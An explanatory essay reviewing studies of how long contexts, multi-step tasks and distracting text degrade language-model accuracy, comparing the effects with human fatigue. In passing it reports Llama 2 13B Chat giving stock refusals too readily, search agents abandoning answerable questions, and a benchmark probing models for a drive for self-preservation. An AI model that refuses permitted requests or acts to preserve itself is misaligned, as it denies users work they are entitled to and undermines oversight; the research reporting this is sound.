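All the models in these experiments are old by now, and newer ones handle long inputs much better. A common test is MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several almost identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. It measures whether a model can find the right passage among distractors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, gives results for a version with eight such requests:

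| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol retained 81% of its score when the input roughly doubled, and GPT-6 Astra retained 96%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome the long-context problem.

That is close to right for this kind of search. But a perfect score can hide a decline, and a curve can look flat because the test doesn't include long enough inputs. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from earlier in the year. GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly on a needle test, but its context window ended at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens, and its scores fell beyond 256,000.

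More of the effect remains on tasks where the model has to use what it finds. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a network of randomly named points and the links between them. In one task, the model lists the points that link directly to a given point. In a harder one, it starts from a point and follows links outwards (breadth-first search). The F1 score combines the share of correct points that the model listed with the share of its listed points that were correct.

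The website Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, retaining 87% of its score. The older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1, retaining 79%. On the simpler task of listing direct links, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network, which makes the task harder. Some of the 12 points that Mythos 5 lost on breadth-first search may therefore reflect the extra work rather than harm from length itself. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links at the same length, which suggests that finding single facts has become much easier than combining many of them.

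Neither benchmark repeats the paired design of Du and colleagues. The scores show that the best models now rarely fail to find a passage or confuse it with similar ones, at least on tests like MRCR. They are weaker evidence of whether a model reasons as well at 500,000 tokens as at 500. Newer models may do better still. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

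Developers also avoid the problem by keeping text out of the context window. When a session outgrows the window, an agent usually compresses the record into a summary, and each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes in its coding software and search earlier parts of the session. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens on long tasks. Its window holds one million tokens, so the full record of the longest of those tasks cannot fit at once.

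### Long searches

An agent's input grows as it works because each query, web page and line of reasoning goes into the context window, including many that don't help with the task. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in four open-weight models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, using questions that can require dozens of searches.

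Each search ended in one of four ways: a confident answer, an answer that the model's reasoning marked as doubtful, giving up, or running out of room or turns. As searches got longer, accuracy fell sharply and more of them ended with the model giving up or offering a doubtful wrong answer, well before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 58% of GLM-4.7's searches and 53% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways.

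Harder questions take longer to research, so length may partly reflect difficulty. Xia and colleagues ran each question five times to see how often a model could answer it. Even on questions that a model usually got right, a good share of its failures came from giving up or from doubtful answers. They also had another model label each step as progress or struggle. These failures were generally more common in searches with more struggle, when length was similar, and in longer searches, when the amount of struggle was similar. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but a bad start could still make an attempt both long and likely to fail.

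This effect of long inputs looks the most like human fatigue, because the agent stops early, after a lot of unsuccessful work, on a question it can often answer. But prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching, up to twice per question, barely changed the share of failed endings on BrowseComp, which went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Changing the contents of the window helped much more. In one method, the agent replaced its record with a summary whenever the record reached 32,000 tokens. GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and only 1.4% of its searches ended with the model giving up or offering a doubtful wrong answer. One plausible reason is that a language model continues the text it is given, and giving up is a likely continuation of a long record of dead ends.

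Part of the gain came from extra searching. The average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 63, and 42% of searches ended without an answer, up from none. Xia and colleagues therefore compared methods for managing the window with several separate attempts by the ordinary agent, at a similar number of tool calls. They discarded attempts that ended in doubt and took the most common remaining answer. The best method for managing the window still did better on BrowseComp and on a related benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. On a third benchmark, where agents gave up less often, separate attempts did as well or better.

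Xia and colleagues could not check whether GPT and Claude models give up in the same way, because the companies usually encrypt the models' reasoning.

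## Long tasks and the build-up of errors

A long input can lower a model's performance even if the extra text doesn't give it more work. A long task does add work, usually as a series of steps that each depend on the ones before. An agent repairing a program, for example, may read dozens of files, edit some of them, run tests and try again. This is the closest parallel to time on task in people. However, long tasks fail more often than short ones even when the worker's performance never declines, so these failures are easily mistaken for fatigue.

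### The decline to expect without fatigue

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability r, given that the earlier steps were right, and that a single mistake ruins the task. This probability is the agent's per-step reliability, and the number of dependent steps, H, is the task's horizon. The chance of finishing is then:

success = r^H

An agent with a per-step success rate of r = 0.9 finishes 81% of two-step tasks but only 19% of 16-step tasks, even though it is as reliable at the sixteenth step as at the first.

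Fatigue would mean that r falls during the run, and researchers cannot tell this from the final score. If r fell evenly from 0.95 at the first step to 0.85 at the sixteenth, the agent would finish 18% of the tasks, almost the same as with r fixed at 0.9. Researchers have to score each step to find fatigue.

The formula also shows why small gains in reliability matter so much. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges it to give the longest task an agent can finish with success rate s, H = ln(s)/ln(r). With r = 0.99, an agent finishes a 69-step task about half the time. With r = 0.999, it finishes a 693-step task equally often, although a short test would barely distinguish the two agents. The formula ignores corrections, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better on long tasks than the formula predicts.

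### Nine models on tasks of up to 32 steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 attempts by nine models at four kinds of task. In three, the model received a series of operations: updating account balances, tracking a variable as its value changed, or editing a short string of characters. In the fourth, an agent followed a hidden chain of points, using a tool to inspect each point and find the next.

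The r^H curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But on the hidden chain, several of the stronger models declined faster than the formula predicts. If r is constant, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, which gives the predictions in the last column.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
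|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

All these success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts. Even so, chance probably does not explain the shortfalls of Llama and Qwen. The later steps were harder, but not necessarily because of fatigue. In 21% of all attempts, for example, the model wrote at least one reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks.

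Mittal also found that in the longer attempts, models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. This is weak evidence that r declined, as it would with fatigue, because some steps may have been wrong only because of an earlier mistake. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 3, its later balances can all be wrong even if it does every later sum correctly. In a 12-step task, an agent with a constant r of 0.95 that never corrected a mistake would have the right result at 88% of the first four steps and 58% of the last four. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from a first mistake, but doesn't explain whether a step could count as correct if it followed properly from a wrong balance.

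Mittal gave models the same operations in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. In the ordinary version, the model received one operation per turn and could see the whole history. A second version kept only recent turns and a record of the current state, and a third put all the operations in one prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the ordinary version, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single prompt.

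Mittal concludes that performance falls because of the number of steps, not the length of the history. The single-prompt result does suggest that taking many turns is not the problem. But shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, which it may have needed, so this part of the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. With at most 32 operations, the full history was also short compared with the inputs in long-input tests.

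One set of figures in the paper is misleading. Mittal gives an average r of 0.61 and, using "the geometric law", projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but Mittal probably calculated r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. If half the combinations had an r of 0.99 and half had 0.23, the average r would be 0.61, but average success would be 46% at 8 steps and 18% at 100. The projections would then describe a mixture of reliable and very unreliable combinations, and no single agent would decline so slowly.

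The choice of models also limits what the study can establish about current AI. The open models range from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and the three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are cheap ones from 2024 and 2025.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a simpler task that avoids the scoring problem. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

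All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns then fell as the run went on. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

The decline came from combining several operations: looking up numbers, adding them and keeping track of the total. When a model only had to look up a number on each turn, or only add two numbers, its accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs, so repetition alone was not the cause. We would expect a tired bookkeeper, by contrast, to get worse at looking things up as well.

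The researchers then replaced the models' real histories with invented ones that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation had little effect on their accuracy. But the more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning". Larger models were no less susceptible. Another wrong sum is a likely way to continue a page of wrong sums, just as giving up is a likely way to continue a record of dead ends.

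This experiment comes close to showing r falling during a run, but it also shows why "fatigue" is the wrong word for the cause. The models began to make mistakes similar to those they had read in the invented histories, even though they had not done the work described there.

Reasoning largely removed the problem in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that developers train reasoning models to reach correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432.

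Current frontier models reason before they answer, so simple self-conditioning probably matters less now than it did in 2025. It may still affect agents on messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed attempts from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, as when an agent kept rewording the same useless search. The estimate is rough, since an agent may also repeat a failed action because it has no better idea.

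### The same steps inside a longer task

A model can do worse on a step before it has done any extra work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Zhao compared 24-step problems with 48-step problems that began with the same 24 steps.

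In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. In a second experiment with new problems, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger effect, getting the first 48 steps right about 31 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps.

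The number of completed steps cannot explain these gaps, because it was the same in both versions. Qwen3-8B also didn't obviously save effort, as a person might when expecting a long day, because it wrote more text per step in the longer problems. The longer lists seem to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. When Zhao doubled their length but still asked for only 24 values, accuracy fell by 11.5 points, although the prompt grew by just 144 tokens. The model also wrote 42% more text, so the cause could be the difficulty of finding the right entry in a longer list, the longer reasoning, or both.

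Zhao also found that, on at least some problems, mistakes accumulated faster in the second half of a run than in the first, as one would expect from fatigue. But when he gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, it was as reliable as on the first 24 steps of a short problem. The later steps were therefore no harder in themselves, and the model had lost none of its ability to do them.

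### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human instead of the number of steps. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

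A time horizon measures how hard an agent's tasks are and gives little information about how long the agent has been working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work for two hours.

Horizons have grown very quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study of March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

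Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that r^H could explain the original data if H counts minutes of human time instead of steps. In this model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work if it has not failed already. A 59-minute horizon then corresponds to a 1.2% chance of failure per minute, and a 40-hour horizon to about 0.03%. The model also predicts that the 80% success horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR found it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

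In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting a curve with an extra parameter, k, that allows the hazard to change during a task. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, which is the opposite of fatigue.

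But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 63% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on 20-minute tasks and 34% on 40-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 63% at ten minutes would fall to 39% at 20 and 15% at 40. The mixture's slower decline makes the hazard appear to fall, although it never changes within any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

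METR's data do contain such a mixture. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task give some information about the mixture. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the main estimates pointed to a rising hazard. But in the newer dataset, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. His method also assumes that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and his own experiments showed that this can be false. METR's data therefore cannot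 establish whether agents become less reliable as they work.

The time a task takes people is also a poor measure of how many steps it involves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. Very long tasks bring further uncertainty because, in January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

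*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are thus better evidence of progress between models than of changes within one model's run.

### The Fatigue Index

A more direct approach is to look for signs of fatigue inside the model. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine three measurements, taken as a model writes, into a "Fatigue Index" between 0 and 1:

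- A, attention to the prompt: the share of attention in the model's last layer that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
- D, drift: the distance between the model's current hidden state (the list of numbers it has computed for the latest token) and its hidden state at the end of the prompt.
- E, entropy: how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely.

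The researchers convert each measurement into a penalty between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty

The attention penalty is 1 − A. The drift penalty grows with distance up to a fixed maximum. The entropy penalty is zero while entropy stays in a "healthy band" from 3.8 to 5.0, and rises when entropy goes above or below it. If a model's attention to the prompt is zero, it has drifted half the maximum distance, and its entropy is 1.9 (half the lower limit), its index is 0.40 + 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.70.

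Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model that Meta released in 2022. It wrote 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens each in response to questions from three datasets. The index rose sharply over the first five tokens and then more slowly. Texts with a higher index were also more repetitive, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. When the researchers used only the first 20 tokens, the correlations fell to about 0.4, so the index was only a modest early predictor of repetition.

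Marwah and colleagues also tested how well the index picked out the most repetitive quarter of the texts in one dataset, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The index scored 0.976, while entropy alone scored 0.954 and drift alone 0.929. Attention alone scored 0.307, worse than chance, even though it has the largest weight in the index. The researchers defend this weight by arguing that attention reflects how well a model follows instructions, but they did not test the index against instruction-following.

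These results support a narrow use of the index, detecting repetitive text from small, old models, but they are much weaker evidence of fatigue. Repetitive text is predictable, so it has low entropy almost by definition, and the index partly detects repetition by measuring this side effect. Some dilution of attention to the opening tokens is also normal as a text grows, and a model's hidden state should change as it moves from reading a question to writing the answer. A rise within five tokens, about four words, is hard to reconcile with a decline that builds up through work.

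The healthy band causes another problem. If entropy is in natural-log units, as is usual, 3.8 is the uncertainty of a choice between about 45 equally likely tokens. A model that knows the answer to a factual question should often be much more certain than that. All nine models the researchers compared had an average entropy below the band. Llama 2 13B Chat had the lowest, 0.3, because it tended to give stock refusals, which the paper calls "safety fatigue". But a model that had learned to refuse too readily would get this result even on its first question, before a long task could have affected it.

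Marwah and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe "cognitive fatigue" as "an intentional analogy", warn against taking it literally and recommend using their index only as a statistical signal.

### What a fresh context restores

If someone sends the same prompt to the same model a million times, with a new context each time and no change to its parameters, the answers will vary a little, but the millionth is as likely to be right as the first. If accuracy fell, we would suspect a server fault or a change to the model by the company. A person who answered the same question even a few hundred times would get bored and eventually have to sleep.

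If an agent has started to fail during a session, a copy of the model that has not yet done any work can be given the record of that session. The copy will be in the same state as the original and should fail at the same rate. The problem is in the text, so deleting or replacing the text can fix it immediately.

Several experiments show that this can work. Zhao's model regained its short-task reliability when it started again from step 24. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept an accurate total. The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied gave up less often when they periodically replaced their records with summaries.

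But a fresh context restores performance only if it includes what the model needs, and Mittal's shortened histories made the decline steeper. A short history is enough for the running-total task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. A programmer who takes over a half-finished repair needs to know much more, including which solutions have already failed. People don't face this trade-off when they rest, since they normally wake up with most of the previous day's knowledge.

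Restarting a model in a new context can also preserve a mistake. Zhao restarted his model from a value he knew was correct. In his first experiment, 28% of the 48-step runs had already gone wrong by step 24. Restarting those runs from the model's own value would have carried the mistake into the new context, so someone would have to check the value first.

*Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether resets could lower a high Fatigue Index. Rebuilding the context every 50 tokens from the prompt and the most recent text lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.34. Inserting the prompt again when attention fell lowered it to 0.32. These figures come from a single question and don't show whether the answers improved. The study also moved the healthy band to between 1.5 and 3.0, so the same text could count as healthy in this study and fatigued in the other study.

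### Agents that stop early or go in circles

Agents most resemble tired workers when they abandon a job they could finish, as the search agents in the study by Xia and colleagues often did. But telling one of those agents to continue barely helped, whereas a tired person can often make an extra effort for a while.

Other agents keep working but stop making progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the researchers placed the same tasks in a longer history of interactions, success fell below 10%. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. In another study in the review, coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed and wrote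 redundant summaries. Each of these actions added more irrelevant text for the agent to read at the next step.

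## Distracting material in the prompt

People also fill the context window with useless text, for example by pasting in a whole email thread to ask about one message. The harm depends heavily on what the text contains, and one sentence can do more damage than several pages.

In one problem from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. If the problem also said that five of the eggs were slightly smaller than the others, the answer would still be $18, but a model that subtracted the small eggs would answer (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = $8.

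The sentence about small eggs is a distractor. A scene from Shakespeare placed before the problem would be unrelated filler. A second figure for the ducks' output, such as 20 eggs a day, would contradict the first, and a model that used it would answer $26. Filler usually does the least harm and contradictions the most.

Rested people get distracted too, so distraction alone is not a sign of fatigue. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the flanker task, a classic psychology experiment in which people respond more slowly and less accurately as distractors increase.

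### Irrelevant facts in word problems

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems, and models solved notably fewer of them. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses much like the one about small eggs. Accuracy on their test, GSM-NoOp, fell by up to 65%, and they concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied how distracting clauses cause errors in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared these clauses with neutral ones containing the same numbers, such as a statement that Janet lives at number 5. For problems that the model solved only with the neutral clause, they copied its internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. This restored the right answer when done by about layer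 22 of the model's 80 layers, but had almost no effect by layer 36. Other experiments suggested that the model chooses which operations to perform between those layers, before it fills in the numbers. The distracted model's main problem was therefore choosing the wrong operations, rather than doing the arithmetic incorrectly.

Attention heads are the components that make the individual attention comparisons. Doubling the output of 134 heads that had been counteracting the wrong plan corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads from other layers corrected 19%, so almost any disturbance could probably have reversed some of the failures. The results suggest damage at one stage of the work rather than a general loss of ability, at least in school mathematics.

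Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-DC to control both the amount of distraction and the difficulty of the problem. Its problems are about the numbers of shops on various campuses. Each answer follows from a known series of steps, and the irrelevant statements describe other shops in the same style. The researchers tested six models on problems of two to five steps, with 1 to 15 irrelevant statements and 100 problems per condition.

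All six models got worse as the number of irrelevant statements grew. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The step accuracy scores are low partly because every line of the working must be right, and a solution that works out an irrelevant quantity fails even if its final answer is correct.

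The losses were steeper on problems with more steps. They would be somewhat steeper even if distractors did equal harm at every step, because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake.

Yang and colleagues also fit a formula in which the error rate grows as a power of the number of irrelevant statements. For Grok, the exponent rises from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. An exponent of 0.49 implies that going from one statement to 15 multiplies the error rate by almost four, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. That exponent therefore cannot be right for the step accuracies above, and the general pattern is more trustworthy than the formula.

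Training can remove most of this weakness. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems and tested them on new ones of up to 15 steps. A copy trained only on clean problems scored 82% without distractors and 36% with them. A copy trained on heavily distracting problems scored 82% without distractors and 78% with them. However, the test used the same kind of distractors as the training, so this may not protect a model against unfamiliar ones.

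### Distractors that resemble the question

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets. The datasets cover answering questions about documents, reasoning, tool use and alignment (for example, whether a model shows social bias or a drive for self-preservation). Each model was given the same questions alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a distractor that another language model had written to resemble the question. The table gives some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

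| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several documents (MuSiQue) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Mini) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Customer service for a shop, with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

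Similar distractors barely lowered Gemini's mathematics score but cut its scores on MuSiQue and customer service by more than half. Other models showed a different pattern. DeepSeek-R1, for example, dropped from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same mathematics test and lost much less than Gemini on MuSiQue. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with the answer, but some that remained may have suggested a wrong answer, which would make them more like contradictions.

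Average losses ranged from about 8% with random documents to 81% with similar distractors. The 81% figure, for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is misleading because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. This model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average of the 11 scores, its loss is 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss from similar distractors is 29% instead of 38%.

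The researchers also sorted the added texts by how closely they resembled the question. The models were less accurate and reasoned for longer when the resemblance was closer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models probably used the extra tokens to check whether the text was relevant.

### Why some models can ignore 128 irrelevant rules

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) found much smaller losses on a logic benchmark. The researchers gave 16 open-weight models a chain of four rules such as "if A then B", with random labels in place of the letters, and asked whether the last item in the chain followed from the first. They mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules. Several models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B, still answered every question correctly with all 128. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy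 with 64 irrelevant rules, but each condition had only 20 questions, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B also scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, but they may simply have favoured "true", which was always the correct answer on these problems. When the researchers added a statement that contradicted the chain and expected the answer "indeterminate", these two models gave it once in 640 attempts. The result for gpt-oss-20b is better evidence of resistance to distraction, because it gave the expected answer to 72.5% of the contradictory problems.

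The irrelevant rules were also easy to ignore because they shared no labels with the chain. A model could start from the given fact and follow matching labels without ever reaching an irrelevant rule. In GSM-DC, irrelevant statements mention the same campuses and shops as the useful ones, and some describe quantities that depend on those in the solution. The problems also require arithmetic, and the scoring covers all the working instead of a single-word answer.

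In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the irrelevant rules harder to ignore by having them share terms with the needed ones. For example, if a problem depends on a rule about students who have passed an exam, a distractor might be another rule about those students. The researchers tested models on 576 problems at each level of distraction. The models reasoned before answering, except where noted in the table.

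| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.4% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 66.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.3% | 26.4 |

The distractors added about 600 tokens. When Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 600 tokens of filler instead, it scored 75.7%, a point below its score with nothing added. The content of the distractors therefore caused nearly all of the drop in its score.

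These distractors barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Part of this robustness may be a ceiling effect. Gemini's errors rose from 2 to 7 out of 576. In log-odds, its accuracy fell more than Claude's, but the comparison is unreliable with so few errors.

### Longer reasoning as help or harm

A tired person can sometimes maintain their performance by trying harder. When a model writes more in response to distractors, the extra reasoning could compensate for them in a similar way, or it could be how they make performance worse.

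The best evidence for compensation comes from switching reasoning on and off in the same model. In the QMFOL tests, distractors lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 21.5 points with reasoning off and 2.6 points with it on. GPT-5.4's score also fell much less with reasoning on. Zheng and colleagues found that models used more tokens when distractors were added, so at least some of the extra reasoning was probably useful.

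Models can produce longer answers to compensate for distractors and still lose accuracy. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added distractors to school mathematics problems in Bangla. Some gave quantities belonging to other people or objects, some gave irrelevant details about the objects in the question, and others described events that had no effect, such as a cancelled purchase. Accuracy fell by up to 41 percentage points in models without extended reasoning, and by 14 to 20 in two reasoning models. On one set of problems, Qwen3 8B's output rose from about 1,800 tokens to 3,500, but its accuracy still fell from 81% to 67%.

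The researchers also trained Gemma 3 12B to write out each problem as a network of quantities and mark the irrelevant ones. It averaged 69% across the original and distracting problems, close to Qwen3 8B's 71%, while using about a ninth as many tokens. A model can therefore resist distraction without long reasoning if it has learned to separate useful facts from irrelevant ones.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found cases where longer reasoning made models perform worse. They told a model it had two things, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning. When the researchers gave it larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the statistics and to about 80% with the code.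 The reasoning often came close to the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest responses to questions with five distractors. But the researchers had not set these lengths, so some responses may have been long because the reasoning had already gone wrong. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, R1 did not show this pattern. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier when the distractors were statistics, and improved with larger budgets when they were code. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic or on the 2023 problems with irrelevant sentences. It seems to reduce accuracy most when a question is so easy that reasoning has little to add.

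Unrelated filler shortens reasoning instead. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare before difficult mathematics problems. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 51% less reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In the two models they tested on problems of different difficulty, the losses were mostly on medium and hard problems.

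The models seemed to identify the Shakespeare text as irrelevant, but they checked their work less. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from samples of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on an easier set of problems and let the model continue. With 16,000 tokens of filler in the prompt, it finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, compared with 21% when the researchers removed the filler.

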